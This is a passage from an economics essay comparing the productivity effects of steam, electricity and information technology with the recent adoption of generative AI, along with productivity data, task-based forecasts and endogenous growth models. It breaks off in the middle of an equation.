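| Information technology, United States | 1996–99 | 0.96 | 0.49 | Not estimated | 1.45 |

Crafts gives the first total as 0.004, which omits the 0.003 from the supplying sector, but the difference is trivial. Only electricity's total includes spillovers, which matters more. Without them, it would be 0.30, slightly above steam's highest figure and about half the lowest figure for information technology (defined here as computers, software and communications equipment).

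### How the estimates changed

Crafts later revised these numbers, and one revision changes the ranking. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) added steamships and extended the steam estimates to 1910. His 2021 article with Pieter Woltjer again covered all three technologies.

| Technology | Crafts, 2004 | Crafts and Woltjer, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 0.01 (1760–1800), 0.02 (1800–30), 0.20 (1830–50), 0.41 (1850–70), 0.31 (1870–1910) | 0.014 (1760–1830), 0.30 (1830–70), 0.31 (1870–1910) |
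| Electricity, United States | No estimate | 0.10 (1899–1919), 0.14 or, with spillovers, 0.37 (1919–29), 0.20 (1929–41) |
| Information technology, United States | 0.68 (1974–90), 0.87 (1991–95), 1.79 (1996–2001) | 0.77 (1974–95), 1.50 (1995–2004), 0.64 (2004–12) |

The conclusion about early steam still holds, but the figure for electricity is now much lower. Averaging the 2021 figures over 1899–1929, with spillovers, gives about 0.19 percentage points a year, roughly a third of the original 0.54. The newer estimates include much less capital deepening from electrical equipment and count spillovers only in the 1920s. In 2002 Crafts wrote that steam had contributed much less than electricity. On the 2021 figures, steam after 1830 added more to British growth than electricity added to American growth in every period except the 1920s, when electricity added more only if spillovers are included.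 Crafts and Woltjer call the electricity estimates more tentative, partly because improvements in electrical equipment are hard to measure.

Information technology ranks first in every version of the comparison. Crafts (2010), in *The Contribution of New Technology to Economic Growth*, judged that by 2006 information technology had raised American labour productivity by about as much as steam had raised Britain's in the 150 years to 1910. The paper's yearly figures add up to about 32 percentage points for information technology and 26 for steam.

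Part of the gap may come from the way statisticians measure prices. They adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine that costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast counts as a large price cut and therefore a large increase in real output. Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, point out that nobody has such price indexes for steam engines and electric motors, which also improved. Crafts roughly estimated in 2004 that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to information technology's contribution. Subtracting that from the 0.68 for 1974–90 leaves about 0.5, which is still more than steam contributed in its best period.

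By these estimates, AI would have to add about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth to match steam at its peak, and about 1.5 to match information technology between 1995 and 2004. Matching information technology would therefore be much harder, even though matching the steam engine sounds like the bolder claim.

### Social saving

Before economists used growth accounting in this way, historians measured a technology's importance by its social saving, the extra cost a society would have borne had it done the same work without that technology. For railways the formula is:

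social saving = (price of water transport − price of rail transport) × quantity that went by rail

If railways carry 100 tonnes of coal at £1 a tonne and canals would have charged £1.50, the social saving is £50. This probably overstates the loss from not having railways, since people would have sent less coal at £1.50. Robert Fogel, who made the method famous in a 1964 book on American railways, deliberately chose an overestimate. He wanted to refute the belief that the railways had been indispensable, and a small number would be more convincing if it came from a method biased towards large ones.

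The results for Britain were small too. Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if James Watt had not invented his improved steam engine in 1769. Britain would still have had water wheels and Thomas Newcomen's older engine. Gary Hawke put the social saving of railways in England and Wales at £9.7 million in 1850, about 1.9% of Britain's GDP of £523 million.

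However, social saving depends heavily on the year. According to the figures in Crafts's 2010 paper, the benefits to railway users in the United Kingdom had reached 12.5% of GDP by 1912. Trains had become cheaper and the network was far larger. The later estimate also includes the value of passengers' time, which accounts for about half the total.

Social saving and growth accounting give different answers mainly because they treat investment differently. Fogel assumed that the money invested in railways would have earned a normal return elsewhere, so he counted only the fall in costs. Growth accounting also counts the investment in tracks and engines, as if that money would not otherwise have been invested.

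Crafts's figures for steam engines in industry between 1870 and 1910 show that their estimated contribution to growth depends heavily on the method used. In constant prices, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0. With 9.659 million horsepower in use by the end of the period, the saving was £37.7 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, this is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. Growth accounting also includes 0.09 points for capital deepening, which brings the total to 0.14, nearly three times as much.

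Growth accounting is the better guide to where growth actually came from, while social saving is closer to what Britain would have lost without the technology. Crafts suspected that many economists would want an answer somewhere in between, because investors with no railways to build would have found other projects, though probably less profitable ones. Similarly, growth accounting will count the capital in data centres as part of AI's contribution even if investors could have earned just as much by building something else.

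### The electric motor and the redesigned factory

In 1987 Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economic historian Paul David replied in a 1991 paper, *Computer and Dynamo*, that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity. Thomas Edison began supplying power in New York in 1882, but American factories did not see large productivity gains until the 1920s.

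In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Machines that needed the most power therefore stood near the engine, whatever the order of the work, and owners often built on several floors to keep the shafts short. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved some fuel but left the shafts, belts and layout unchanged.

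The bigger gains came when owners put a separate electric motor on each machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Crafts and Woltjer cite Warren Devine's list of the benefits, which includes flexible layouts, easier handling of materials, single-storey plants and lighter buildings. All of these saved capital, so a factory could produce more from the same investment.

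The change took decades because the old factories still worked. An owner with a sound four-storey mill had little reason to demolish it for a better layout, so owners redesigned only when their buildings wore out or their firms expanded. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design the new kind of factory. Some of the delay with any new technology may be due to measurement, since statistics tend to miss investment in reorganisation and training. The resulting pattern is called the productivity J-curve.

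David also found that total factor productivity tended to accelerate most in industries where the use of electric motors grew fastest in the 1920s. Crafts based his spillover estimates on this pattern. This evidence is suggestive, but firms that bought many motors may also have been better managed. Crafts and Woltjer note that economists have no agreed method for measuring spillovers.

Even if the estimate is right, electricity explains only about a quarter of the acceleration in American productivity growth in the 1920s. Total factor productivity growth rose from 0.64% a year in 1909–19 to 1.63% in 1919–29, while electricity's contribution, including spillovers, rose from about 0.06 to 0.30 percentage points. David's account is still a good explanation of why electricity took so long to raise productivity.

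### Are the delays getting shorter?

Crafts estimates that steam took about 80 years to have a major effect on productivity, counting from Watt's engine, and that electricity took about 40, counting from the first commercial power stations. Edquist and Henrekson give 40 to 50 years for both electricity and information technology, and for steam about 90 years from Watt's engine or 140 from the original invention. An argument that AI will take "as long as electricity" therefore depends on whether AI began with the first programs of the 1950s, the neural networks of 2012 or the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

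Crafts nevertheless thought that societies were getting faster at benefiting from new technologies. Microchips date from 1959, and by the late 1980s information technology was already adding more to growth each year than steam ever had. Crafts thought the real paradox was that economists found this disappointing. The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021) reports that he expected AI to benefit the economy sooner than steam or electricity did, because of better science, more spending on research and more sophisticated capital markets.

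This seems plausible, but three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and all three are successes. A technology that has not yet raised productivity may be at the stage electricity had reached in 1900, or it may never raise it much, and an observer cannot tell which from the delay alone.

### Why steam hardly shows in the Industrial Revolution

British labour productivity grew by 0.2% a year between 1760 and 1800 and by 0.3% between 1800 and 1830, according to Crafts and Woltjer. Steam, the technology people most associate with the Industrial Revolution, contributed only 0.014 percentage points a year, about a twentieth of that growth.

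Bad data probably do not explain steam's small estimated effect on growth. Edquist and Henrekson quote Joel Mokyr's warning that national income estimates for eighteenth-century Britain can only be "controlled conjectures", but the case for a small effect rests mainly on how few steam engines there were. Even if Crafts's estimate were five times too low, steam would have added only 0.07 percentage points a year to growth.

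In 1830 Britain had about 165,000 horsepower of steam power, no more than it had of water power. Steam engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock, and the income from them was about 0.4% of national income. Because that share was so small, even 20% annual growth in steam power would have added only 0.08 percentage points to annual economic growth through capital deepening.

Steam's share of economic growth stayed small because early engines burned too much coal. Newcomen's engines used about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, and Watt's used 12.5. High-pressure engines used 5 in the mid-nineteenth century, and later ones used 2. High-pressure engines needed stronger boilers, and engineers did not fully understand why high pressure saved coal until the theory of heat explained it around 1850. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and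 1830, but only £8 by 1870. Computers, by contrast, became cheaper almost from the start.

Crafts's figures for steam leave out spillovers, so they could be too low. The omission seems minor before 1850. Von Tunzelmann pointed out that inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and Hawke found that early railways hardly changed where firms located, because canals had already made large industrial towns possible. Later spillovers were probably larger. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, delivered smoother power and made larger factories practical, and steamships let countries specialise more. Including these effects would raise the estimate of steam's contribution to growth, but mostly for the years after the Industrial Revolution.

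Steam was only one of many new technologies. Crafts added up the contributions of cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways between 1780 and 1860, which together accounted for 0.46 of the 0.78 percentage points of labour productivity growth. Productivity growth after 1780 exceeded that of the previous eighty years by about the same amount. In the 2021 article, a similar group of industries produced 29% of the country's output but 65% of its total factor productivity growth, and cotton alone accounted for 26%. These totals include railways and steam-powered mills, so they overlap with steam's own contribution.

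Crafts argued that the Industrial Revolution was essentially a new way of inventing. If so, growth should have sped up gradually. British total factor productivity growth did keep rising, from 0.29% a year in 1760–1800 to 0.37% in 1800–30 and 0.71% in 1830–60. Crafts (2023), in *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution*, found that productivity growth peaked in the third quarters of both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. These patterns fit the argument but do not prove it, because growth accounts do not measure better methods of invention separately from their results in cotton, iron and other industries.

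The cluster explanation has the most direct support for the period before 1860. Steam was a minor part of the cluster for so long because its share was small. The method of invention may matter more in the long run, but growth accounting can hardly test whether it does.

Growth accounting may also miss some of the ways technologies helped each other. Steam pumps let miners dig deeper for coal, and cheap coal helped the iron industry. If a steam pump made a new ironworks profitable, growth accounting would count the ironworks as ordinary investment and attribute none of it to steam. Crafts and Woltjer describe the method as a way to find the "proximate" sources of growth, which researchers then have to explain using other evidence.

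### What growth figures leave out

GDP measures what people buy, so growth figures largely miss what a new product is worth to people beyond its price. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow estimated that the internet was worth about $2,500 to each American in 2005 when they counted the value of the time people spent on it, compared with $50 under a conventional calculation.

GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home. An electric washing machine that saves a family five hours a week raises GDP when the family buys it, but the hours saved add nothing to it unless someone spends them in paid work. Electricity's contribution to growth, 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year, therefore reflects very little of how much it changed domestic life.

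A country's growth figures can also include benefits that went abroad. Knick Harley estimated that the British gained the equivalent of about 11% of Britain's 1841 income from the growth of cotton textiles during the Industrial Revolution. The estimate would have been 25% if he had valued the industry's output without allowing for falling export prices. Much of the difference went to foreign customers through cheaper cloth.

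Military and political effects are even harder to include in growth accounts. Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that general purpose technologies typically bring broad military and political changes as well as economic ones, and that these changes unfold gradually and at different times. Railways carried armies to the front, and steam gunboats helped European states force their way into China. Growth accounts include the cost of building a gunboat but omit its effects on the people it was used against.

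## How fast AI is spreading and what it has done to productivity

Steam added little to British growth until enough industries used it. Data on how many people and firms use AI, and for how much of their work, are therefore an early guide to its economic effects. Most working-age Americans now use generative AI at least occasionally, but far fewer use it every day. Economists disagree about whether it has raised national productivity yet.

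### Generative AI, the personal computer and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) compares how quickly Americans took up generative AI, the personal computer (PC) and the internet. Its AI figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which each quarter asks about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside their job. Anyone who answers yes to either question counts as a user.

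Respondents belong to a commercial panel of about 15 million people who signed up online. The panel is not a random sample, so the survey company invites people in proportions that match the population by age, sex, education, income and other traits, and the economists then weight the answers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey closely matches government figures for hours worked, earnings and working from home. Its estimate of ChatGPT use is also close to the estimate from a survey that picked addresses at random and included people without internet access. People who answer online surveys for money may still be unusually keen on new software, but these checks suggest the error is not huge.

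About three years after each technology reached the mass market, roughly 20% of working-age Americans used a PC, 30% used the internet and 55% used generative AI. The comparison counts from the launch of the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By the second quarter of 2026, the share using generative AI had reached 61.8%, according to the data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026).

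AI's lead is much smaller at work. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* finds that workers took up generative AI faster than the PC, but an earlier version found that they took it up as fast. For late 2024, the earlier version estimated that 23% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and the published version puts the share at 27%. The companion series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) shows that 45.2% of employed adults used it for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026, up from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024.

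The choice of launch dates affects the result. PC adoption would look even slower if measured from 1977, when Apple began selling the Apple II. AI adoption would look slower if measured from 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an earlier language model.

A bigger problem is that the three technologies differed greatly in how easy they were to start using. The cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, more than $5,000 in today's money. ChatGPT was free and ran in a web browser on computers and phones that people already owned. It therefore spread quickly in large part because PCs and the internet were already in place. Workers and schools have had to adjust just as quickly whatever the reason, but the speed is weak evidence that people valued AI more than their parents valued computers.

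Counting any use also treats someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month the same as a programmer who works with one all day. In late 2024, 45% of working-age adults used generative AI, but only 10% of workers used it every workday, and workers as a whole used it for between 1% and 7% of their work hours.

### Firms, workers and daily use

Surveys of workers show much higher AI use than surveys of firms. At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms and about 41% of workers used AI, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026). Most firms are small, and the firm figure counts a bakery with three employees as much as a bank with 100,000. Workers can also use a chatbot without their employer having decided to adopt AI.

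The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms. McKinsey, a consulting company, surveys whichever firms agree to answer, many of them large corporations. Gallup, a polling company, surveys employees. The earlier figures below come from Baily and colleagues. The late-2026 figures come from Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, which reports the Census data, and from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*.

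| Survey | What counts as use | Earlier result | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, firms | AI in any business function | 17% (March 2026) | About 25% |
| McKinsey, firms | AI use by the firm | 88% (November 2025) | No comparable figure |
| Gallup, employees | At work, at least a few times a year | 50% (late 2025) | 53% |
| Gallup, employees | At work, daily | 13% (late 2025) | 16% |

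The McKinsey and Census figures differ mainly because large firms use AI far more than small ones. Use also varies by industry, and the Census share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. A change in the Census question complicates comparisons over time. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only for its accounts might therefore have changed its answer from no to yes without changing how it used AI.

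The share of adults using AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, according to polls in the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by the research organisation NORC. The trend at work is less certain. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) tracks three surveys of generative AI use at work, two of which show continued growth and one a fall. It also reports that only 4% of firms, on balance, expect to start using AI in the next three years. If these expectations are right, most further growth will have to come from heavier use by firms that already have it.

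Since August 2025 the Real-Time Population Survey has shown workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they do and which of those they use generative AI for. Bick and colleagues describe the result as "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use generative AI in four out of five occupations, but the share exceeds 70% in only one occupation in six and for no single task. Many people who could use AI for a task therefore work alongside others who already do.

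One reason may be that learning to use AI takes effort. Workers who have used generative AI for longer use it for more of their tasks, and those whose jobs include a task that suits AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. We would expect this pattern if people learn to use AI for one obvious purpose and then find others. If so, use within each occupation should keep rising even if the models stop improving.

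### Is generative AI a general purpose technology?

Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) agreed with Baily and colleagues that generative AI appears to meet all three usual conditions for a general purpose technology: wide use, continuing improvement and further inventions in the sectors that use it. Their study, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, was written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

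Wide use is the easiest of the three to show. On improvement, the OECD study found that the computing power used to train AI models had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. But this measures effort, and a technology that improves only because people spend more on it may not raise productivity. Baily and colleagues therefore look for improvement at a given cost, where the evidence is strong. A $349 graphics chip could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 chip could do 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a calculation fell by about 98%. Better methods also halved the cost of training a model of a given size roughly every eight months.

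The evidence on further inventions comes largely from patents. The OECD study counted 32,780 generative AI patents in software from 2000 to 2023, 5,994 in life and medical sciences, 5,473 in business solutions and 1,420 in banking and finance, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land. Later patents cited more than 80% of the generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 within three years. The patents that cited generative AI patents published in 2018 came from 34 fields of technology, including transport and medical devices.

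These numbers show that inventors in many fields have drawn on generative AI, but they are weaker evidence of its generality than they seem. The standard international classification has only 35 fields, and a large enough set of patents from almost any area of computing would attract citations from most of them. A better test would compare generative AI with other technologies of similar age and size. Moser and Nicholas made a similar comparison for electricity and found it less general than chemistry. If electricity could fail a patent test, AI's success on an easier one is only weak evidence that AI is general.

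*Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counts patent families, which group together all the filings for one invention. It found about 14,000 generative AI families published in 2023 and 37,808 in 2025. Only about 9% of the 2025 families had filings in two or more jurisdictions, which cost more and suggest that the applicant expects to sell something. Those international families grew by 71% over the two years, while the total grew by about 170%. Patent counts also partly reflect companies' filing strategies. The Japanese investment group SoftBank alone accounted for nearly 8% of the 2025 total, with almost 3,000 families that it had filed in 2023.

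Baily and colleagues also list reasons why AI might pass every test and still disappoint. Firms may fail to reorganise, or take decades to do so, as they did with computers. The gains from older digital technologies may also be fading. Since the recent growth trend includes those gains, generative AI would have to replace them before it could raise growth above that trend.

### American productivity since 2022

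The recent rise in US labour productivity growth, from about 1.5% to 2.2% a year, looks much the same when the pandemic period is excluded. Chad Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (August 2026), published by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, excludes it by starting in mid-2022. Measured productivity jumped and then fell back in 2020–22, probably because of changes in who was working and how hard, not in what the economy could produce.

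The difference of 0.7 percentage points compounds over time. After ten years, output per hour is 24.3% higher at 2.2% annual growth and 16.1% higher at 1.5%. Each hour of work then produces about 7% more than it would have on the old trend (1.243 ÷ 1.161 ≈ 1.071).

Past booms were larger. Between 1995 and 2004 productivity grew by nearly 3% a year. Ten years at that rate would leave output per hour about 16% higher than growth of 1.5% a year would. Syverson estimates that earlier general purpose technologies raised growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two. If all of the recent acceleration came from AI, AI's boost to growth would be about half to two-thirds as large as in those booms, but more than steam added to British growth in its best period.

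Whether recent growth looks fast also depends on the past period it is compared with. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the official release for the second quarter. By that standard, Americans have had several years of normal productivity growth after an unusually bad decade. Recent figures are also subject to revision. The bureau first put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.4% and three months later at 2.1%, The Tribune reported.

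AI probably did not start the acceleration, because spending on AI was tiny compared with the economy at the time. Syverson points out that Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusual rates as the pandemic eased, which fits the timing better. AI could have become the cause later, and this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

The evidence for a period of high productivity growth is much weaker in total factor productivity than in labour productivity. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026) used a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model estimated the probability that the economy was in a high-growth period at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity.

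The two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s, when labour productivity began to accelerate first. To see what economists could have known then, the San Francisco Fed ran its model on data ending in 1997. The probabilities were rising but inconclusive, even though the boom had already begun. A boom could likewise be under way now. But the 1990s are a case in which the boom did arrive, and it would be useful to know how often similar readings occurred without one.

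The economist Philip Luck interprets the productivity data more pessimistically in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He cites the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity, which adjusts for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment. This measure grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

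Luck thinks that firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and later hired fewer. Output kept growing at its old pace with hardly any extra hours, so output per hour rose without any new technology. In the 1990s boom, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% to 5% a year. The article overstates the slowdown in hours by saying that they are now falling. The BLS release shows that hours in the nonfarm business sector rose by 0.4% in 2025, though growth that slow still fits Luck's explanation.

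The San Francisco Fed attributes the gap between the two measures to investment in better tools, while Luck finds that capital growth has slowed since the 2010s. Both can be right, because labour productivity depends on capital per hour worked, which grows faster if growth in hours slows more than growth in capital. For example, if annual growth fell from 3% to 2.5% for capital and from 1.5% to 0.4% for hours, capital per hour would grow by about 2.1% a year instead of 1.5%.

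The disagreement matters for government budgets. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget forecasts for Congress, began to assume that AI would raise future productivity. Luck calculates that the US government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the labour-driven part of the acceleration fully reversed.

### Have the industries that use AI most improved most?

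If AI were causing the acceleration, productivity growth should have risen most in the sectors that use AI most. Syverson tested this by calculating each sector's contribution to national productivity growth, which is its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked. A sector with 10% of hours and 3% growth contributes 0.3 points. He then compared how much each contribution changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the employment-weighted share of the sector's firms that used AI in 2025.

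Productivity improved more in sectors that used AI more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail largely explains this weakness, because its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation and makes chance a much less likely explanation. Syverson rightly calls this thin statistical ice. With so few sectors, a researcher can often find one whose removal gives a stronger result, and retail's gains are evidence that something other than AI can raise productivity.

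Two other tests gave conflicting results. Luck tried six measures of industries' exposure to AI and found that none predicted which industries' productivity had accelerated by 2024, though his measure of how many surplus workers each industry had kept did predict which ones later slowed growth in hours worked. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that industries with higher AI use had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States, a statistically significant relationship.

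Part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. Exposure scores predict which jobs AI could affect, but in the Real-Time Population Survey they explain only 5% to 53% of the variation in actual use between occupations. Clerical workers, for example, use AI less than their scores predict, perhaps because of rules about private data. A test based on actual use should therefore be more sensitive than one based on exposure. But none of these comparisons can show causation, because well-run industries may adopt new tools early and also improve for other reasons.

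Managers mostly report small effects so far. *NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026) summarises a survey of firms in four countries, in which around 70% used AI but over 80% said it had not affected their productivity or employment in the past three years. Top executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies saw some effect on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier.

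### The productivity J-curve

Supporters of AI attribute weak productivity figures to national accounts, which generally record what firms spend on retraining staff and redesigning work but not the value of the result. If employees spend a year reorganising an office, for example, statisticians count only their hours, whereas they would count a new office building as output.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. When AI arrives, five of them spend a year redesigning everyone's work. Measured output falls to 95, so measured productivity drops by 5%. If the new design is worth the five units those workers would have made, true output is still 100. The following year the five return to their old jobs, and the new design raises output to 110. Measured productivity rises by 15.8%, from 95 to 110, although the true gain is 10%. On a graph, measured productivity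 dips and then climbs in a rough J shape.

Total factor productivity is also mismeasured in the second year. The new design is a kind of capital, but statisticians do not count it as an input, so all the extra output it produces looks like technological progress.

Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that measurements could understate productivity for well over a decade after a new technology appears, and that the total error could exceed 10%. Such a long delay makes the theory hard to refute, because slow growth could mean that firms are investing heavily in reorganisation, and fast growth could mean that the investment has paid off. Measured productivity would dip in the same way if firms wasted a lot of effort on a useless technology.

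Putting numbers on the J-curve theory shows that it can plausibly explain a few years of disappointing growth, but not a few decades. For measured growth to be one percentage point a year too low, uncounted investment would have to rise by about 1% of GDP every year. After five years it would equal 5% of GDP, more than twice the share that the five big technology companies spent on capital in 2026. After 20 years it would equal a fifth of the economy, which is very hard to believe.

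Researchers can also look for the uncounted investment directly, by asking firms how many hours they spend on training and redesign. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred it from share prices, on the theory that investors pay for assets that accountants miss. That method is less convincing for AI now, because high share prices may only show that investors are too optimistic. A better test would follow firms over time. If the J-curve is the right explanation, the firms that reorganised most should fall behind at first and later overtake the others.

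### Forecasts built from tasks

Economists who do not want to wait for the data often forecast AI's effect by dividing the economy into tasks:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI affects tasks that make up 10% of the economy's costs and makes them 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 2% less.

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu drew on research suggesting that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and assumed that it would be profitable to use for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Two experiments with writers and customer-service agents suggested average labour savings of 27%. Because labour is only part of the cost of a task, Acemoglu reduced this to a 14.4% saving in total cost. Multiplying 4.6%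 by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Later estimates are much higher. A 2025 OECD study of the Group of Seven (G7) rich countries forecast that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries best placed to use it, including the United States. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, published in November 2025, used the company's chatbot, Claude, to estimate how long the work in 100,000 conversations would have taken with and without AI. The average estimated time saving was 80%, and Anthropic calculated that existing models could add 1.8 points a year to American labour productivity growth over ten years. In January 2026 the company lowered that figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after accounting for tasks at which Claude fails.

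Changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time shows where most of the gap comes from:

| Share of tasks affected | Labour saving on each task | Total factor productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 4.6% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 19.9% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 19.9% | 80% | 8.5% |

Using Anthropic's figures for time savings triples the result, and assuming that firms use AI for every task it can help with more than quadruples it. Together, the two changes give a gain of about 0.8 points a year. Labour productivity would rise by more, perhaps 1.4 points, because firms would also buy more equipment. That is in the same range as Anthropic's figures, so the share of tasks for which firms use AI matters most, followed by the saving on each task.

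Acemoglu's assumption of 23% for that share now looks too low. It came from a study of computer vision, which often needs cameras and custom software, whereas a chatbot subscription costs a few dollars a week. But assuming universal use is too generous for the near future, since use does not exceed 70% for any task in the Real-Time Population Survey.

Anthropic's 80% estimate is probably too high for the average task, because people bring Claude the work they expect it to be good at and the estimate leaves out the time they later spend checking the answers. Researchers who rely on conversation records may also misjudge which tasks AI affects. Bick and colleagues found that OpenAI's classification put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that officially includes that task. Most of the other users editing text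 were presumably working on a report or a contract as part of some other job.

As a rough check, workers themselves reported in late 2024 that AI saved them time equal to 1.4% of all work hours. Vistage, an executive-coaching company, cites a later estimate of 1.6% from the same survey team, which could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. If that is right, AI had already raised productivity more by early 2025 than Acemoglu expected it to in a decade.

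However, workers can save time with AI without producing more. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) describes a study of 200 employees at an American technology company who finished tasks faster with AI, filled the time with other work and took fewer breaks. Their output rose if the other work was valuable, but their hours may have risen too. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed about 750 executives, who perceived larger gains than the researchers could find in measures such as revenue. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) adds that the gains seem to come mainly from new products and higher demand, not lower costs, so a forecast based only on cost savings would miss them.

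Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Programmers also have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, which limits how much faster coding can increase releases. For example, if writing code took 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, calls such remaining steps bottlenecks and expects better tools and reorganisation to ease them.

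Downloads did not rise as much as releases either. Some of the new software may serve small groups who could not have afforded a programmer, and some may not have been needed.

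## Growth models and the case that AI could exceed any single technology

Task-based forecasts assume that AI will make some of the economy's work cheaper while people keep doing the rest. The same was true of every earlier machine. An electric motor turned the lathe, but people still set it up, sold what it made and thought of the next product. Some economists think AI could have a larger effect than electricity because it might eventually do nearly all work, including research, so the supply of people would no longer limit growth.

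Garfinkel distinguishes between general purpose technologies, such as electricity and the digital computer, and revolutionary ones. He thinks AI is already starting to be a general purpose technology, but says only that it could become a revolutionary one. It would do so if it replaced human labour in most domains, and its closest parallels would then be the Neolithic Revolution (the beginning of farming) and the Industrial Revolution. "Revolutionary" here means much the same as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative", but it also names a cause, the replacement of labour, whose effects economists can model.

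### Why growth has stayed steady

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years (Jones, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026). Electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without visibly changing the long-run rate. Computers didn't visibly change it either, although a desktop now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) suggests that all these inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%.

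An equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 shows how that could be true:

growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so twice as many of them make less than twice the progress. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. For growth to stay constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which gives:

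steady growth of technology = (λ ÷ β) × growth of research effort

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses values from earlier research equivalent to λ = 1 and β = 3. With these values, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year. If the number of researchers stopped growing, technological progress would gradually slow towards zero.

The equation also shows why a better research tool raises growth only temporarily. If a new instrument doubles δ, growth doubles at first, but researchers then use up the easier ideas sooner. Growth returns to its old rate, with technology only about 26% more advanced than it would otherwise have been (the cube root of 2 is 1.26).

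### When machines do the research

AI could change R itself. If programmers make AI software twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of computers is fixed, so that R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes:

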